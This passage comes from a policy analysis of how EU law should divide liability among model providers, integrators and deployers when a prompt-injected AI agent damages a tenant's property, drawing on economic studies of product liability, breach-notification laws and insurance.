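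As a side effect, the provider would probably ban risky uses altogether. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares how innovation changed in affected and unaffected fields after liability risk rose suddenly for US suppliers of the polymers in medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers' patenting in polymers did not change significantly.

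The risk rose after a company that made jaw implants went bankrupt and injured patients sued its supplier, DuPont. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, explain that large suppliers left the market because their liability was out of proportion to the profit they expected. A model provider that earns €167 a month from the tenant's integrator might likewise decide that boilers aren't worth the risk. The parallel isn't exact, because agents may become a main source of income for model companies, which would then lose far more by refusing to support them.

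Integrators might also switch to free models from volunteers, who aren't liable under the PLD. In Tsoy's model, products built on open models generally get less safety work in total, because no provider does the work that benefits every product.

#### The integrator alone

If only one company can be liable, the integrator is the best choice, with a total cost of €400,000 in the example. The integrator controls the tool executor and can test the whole agent. It can also choose a more resistant model, which gives the model provider a commercial reason to improve. But the integrator can't correct the model itself, and a small integrator may not be able to pay damages.

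An integrator might respond to liability by asking users to confirm too many actions, since these requests are easy to add and let it try to blame whoever approved the action. It might also rely on warnings when it should fix the product. No study cited here has measured either effect for agents.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agent's permitted scope and for missing logs. Account holders would be responsible if they knowingly overrode required warnings and confirmations. Holding account holders responsible is reasonable when the warning is rare and clear, such as one about pipes freezing at −8°C. If the rule applied to every warning, integrators would have an incentive to add more warnings. The PLD reduces that incentive, because a warning can't make a defective agent safe and people's inattention is foreseeable.

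#### The deployer alone

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. He points out that a company is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. If it could avoid responsibility by using software instead, it would have a reason to replace careful employees with unreliable AI. He cites Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for the discount it had promised.

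This is a good argument for placing some liability on the deployer, which decides whether to use an agent at all and how many accounts to connect. It is a weaker argument for placing all liability there, because the property manager can't inspect the code or retrain the model. The deployer's check alone also leaves a total of €550,000, the worst result for any single precaution. A manager that faced every claim might stop the agent from reading outside mail, which would be safe but remove much of the product's value.

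*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that the person who approves the last step may face liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error does not. An employee who taps "approve" on a misleading screen is easier to identify than the designer who chose its wording.

#### All three jointly

Joint liability protects the tenant best, because the tenant can recover full compensation as long as one of the liable companies is solvent. It also gives each company a reason to find out what the others are doing, since it may have to pay for their mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is so fragmented that duties to disclose information don't adequately solve it. A company that only receives documents from its supplier has less reason to ask questions than one that may also be liable for the supplier's mistakes.

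Under joint liability, what each company spends on safety depends on how the companies divide the loss among themselves. If each bears a fixed third, the deployer has too little reason to carry out its check. If contracts shift almost all of the loss to the integrator, the result is close to holding the integrator alone liable. Shares based on which precautions each company neglected would work better, but courts would have to investigate all three companies for each loss, which could cost more than the tenant's furniture was worth. Joint liability could also lead the model provider to withhold features from small integrators, since it would have to pay if they went bankrupt.

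#### The present EU mix

EU law combines strict liability on the integrator with more limited liability for the other two companies and duties that authorities enforce.

The PLD expressly covers component makers and related services, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* overstates the EU position when it claims that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability for failures in the different parts of an agent. The claim is more accurate for lost money and leaked data, where liability depends on older rules that weren't written for agents.

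The mix places the main liability on the company that can prevent the furniture damage most cheaply, but it is less convincing for the other losses. An integrator that weighs only its PLD liability has good reason to add the frost rule, but almost none to protect the €3,000. The bank has reason to protect that money if it must refund the payment, and it can set a spending limit that works whatever the agent does, so it may be the cheapest cost avoider for that loss.

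Under this mix of rules, the model provider has the weakest legal incentive to spend on safety. It can blame the integrator's design, and its terms usually cap what the integrator can recover. The CRA also doesn't treat a model that the provider offers only online as part of the integrator's product. This resembles the one-sided regulation that Laufer and colleagues warn about. However, the AI Act imposes some duties on model providers, and competition for customers gives them another reason to invest in safety.

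A better division would keep strict liability on the integrator and make the model provider pay when it has concealed a weakness or when the integrator can't pay for damage to which a defective model contributed. The PLD already allows the tenant to claim from the provider in the second case. It is harder to make more of the harm compensable without making companies liable for losses they can neither prevent nor insure.

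### What breach-notification laws did to security

No comparable evidence exists yet on liability for AI agents. The closest evidence on cybersecurity comes from US laws that require companies to tell customers about data breaches. California adopted the first in 2002, and every other state followed.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) examined the web servers of 213,810 companies, using Internet Archive records of the server software many of them ran. It compared how that software changed at companies in California and elsewhere after California's data breach disclosure law. The law made the Californian companies' software 1.8% to 2.8% newer, and by one estimate about ten days newer on average. The effect was strongest among larger companies. The improvement was small, but companies with older software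 were more likely to suffer a breach.

The comparison may understate the effect, because the law also covered companies outside California that had customers there. Murciano-Goroff cites an earlier finding that such laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%, partly because customers who are warned can protect themselves. Later studies reached different conclusions about whether the laws reduced the number of breaches.

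These laws worked largely through bad publicity. Companies that hid a breach risked lawsuits, but the laws didn't make every company pay for the harm a breach caused. They are therefore better evidence about the CRA's reporting duty than about the PLD. The CRA's duty may have a weaker effect, because its reports go to authorities and affected users, not to the general public. Installing a server update is also much simpler than redesigning an agent's permissions. The laws' modest effect is a reason not to expect reporting alone to make agents safe.

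### Compliance as a defence

Some companies would like protection from liability if they follow the safety rules. The PLD gives them no such defence. Introducing one would make costs more predictable, and a small integrator would know when it had done enough.

The drawback is that a company would have no reason to do more than the rules require. If the rules in the example required only permission limits, an integrator that adopted them would avoid liability and do nothing more, leaving €300,000 of harm. Shavell prefers strict liability to regulation when the state knows less than companies do about risks and precautions. Prompt injection fits this condition well, since attack methods change faster than technical standards.

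A defence also encourages companies to spend on the measures it names. Many US breach laws don't require notification if the lost data was encrypted. According to Murciano-Goroff, earlier research found that hospitals encrypted more in states with notification laws, and that companies invested more in encryption where this exemption applied. Encryption reduces the harm from a breach but doesn't keep intruders out. If a defence for agents depended on asking for confirmation, integrators would probably add confirmation requests, whether or not anyone read them.

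The nearest evidence on compliance as a defence comes from medical devices. In 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal approval overrides state liability law for devices that passed the strictest review. Galasso and Luo (2024) found that litigation over these devices then fell, and they used the ruling to confirm that less litigation goes together with more new products.

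An EU defence based on the CRA would rest on much weaker checks, because most manufacturers under the CRA assess their own products, whereas a US authority reviews those medical devices before sale. A company could then escape liability by relying on its own risk assessment. The case for a defence would be stronger if an independent body had tested the complete agent against attackers who adapt, and if the protection ended when a serious new attack method became known.

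### Compulsory insurance

Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an attack causes €960,000 of damage in 100 flats, and the integrator could prevent it by spending €30,000 a year. The expected damage is €96,000 a year, so the precaution is worthwhile. But if the integrator has only €200,000, it can't lose more than that, and its own expected loss is €20,000 a year. It therefore saves money by skipping the precaution and risking bankruptcy.

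Compulsory insurance can correct this if the premium reflects the risk. An insurer would have to charge at least €96,000 a year without the precaution and much less with it, so the integrator would spend the €30,000 on the precaution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the premium in effect brings the expected loss forward and spreads it over time, and that the law would have to require insurance because a company has no interest in insuring losses it would never pay. Studies of environmental liability provide evidence for both the problem and the remedy.

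Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if insurers can't observe their precautions. Every integrator would then pay the same premium and have nothing to lose from an accident. An insurer can fairly easily test whether an agent refuses to switch off the heating in freezing weather, but will find it harder to judge how a model will respond to future attacks.

*Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did, from broad and expensive policies to specialised ones that require and reward particular safeguards. That may take time, because insurers have few claims to learn from. If the EU made insurance compulsory before specialised policies were available, high premiums could drive small integrators out of the market, including careful ones. Compulsory cover would also achieve little if policies could exclude AI or cyberattacks.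 The EU could begin by requiring insurance for agents that control physical equipment, where damage is easier to measure and simple limits are easier to verify.

### Does liability chill innovation?

Business groups opposed the revision of EU product liability mainly because they feared it would harm innovation and competitiveness. The economist Michael Porter raised a similar concern in 1990, when he called US product liability so extreme and uncertain that it slowed innovation. Lawsuits cost money and distract engineers, and a company may delay a new product until it knows what standard the courts will apply.

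The 2024 study by Galasso and Luo gives this argument some support. They combined data on lawsuits and applications to sell new products for 45 leading medical device companies between 1995 and 2020. During major litigation, the sued companies were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. Other companies selling that type of device also introduced fewer new devices, though the effect was smaller.

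Other findings from the same study support the opposite side. The decline didn't spread to other types of device, the companies didn't patent less, and new product introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

Galasso and Luo also summarise earlier research showing that liability doesn't always discourage innovation. Among large US companies in the 1980s, higher liability insurance premiums went together with more spending on research, although this doesn't prove that one caused the other. When some states reduced doctors' liability, patenting of medical devices fell compared with other states. Doctors who face fewer claims have less reason to pay for technology that reduces risk.

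These results transfer to AI agents only in part. Large US device companies can survive years of mass litigation, but a small integrator may not. The litigation in the study lasted about seven years on average, and a recovery after that long is little help in an industry where models go out of date within months. But software companies can correct a product far more quickly than implant makers can. US lawyers advise companies to be cautious about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the change may suggest that the old version was defective. That reason for delay is weaker under the PLD, where a later improvement doesn't by itself prove a defect.

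Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. If an agent is profitable only because tenants pay for their own ruined furniture, its price leaves out part of its cost, and fewer companies should use it. But useful products also bring benefits that their makers can't charge for, and full liability could keep some of them off the market. This is a reason to support research or safety work publicly rather than leave injured people to pay for innovation.

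The objection is strongest where companies can't tell what the law requires of them, or where they would have to pay for attacks that no affordable precaution could stop. It is weak in the case of the burst pipes, because an integrator can write the frost rule in a day, and having to do so is unlikely to keep a useful heating agent off the market.
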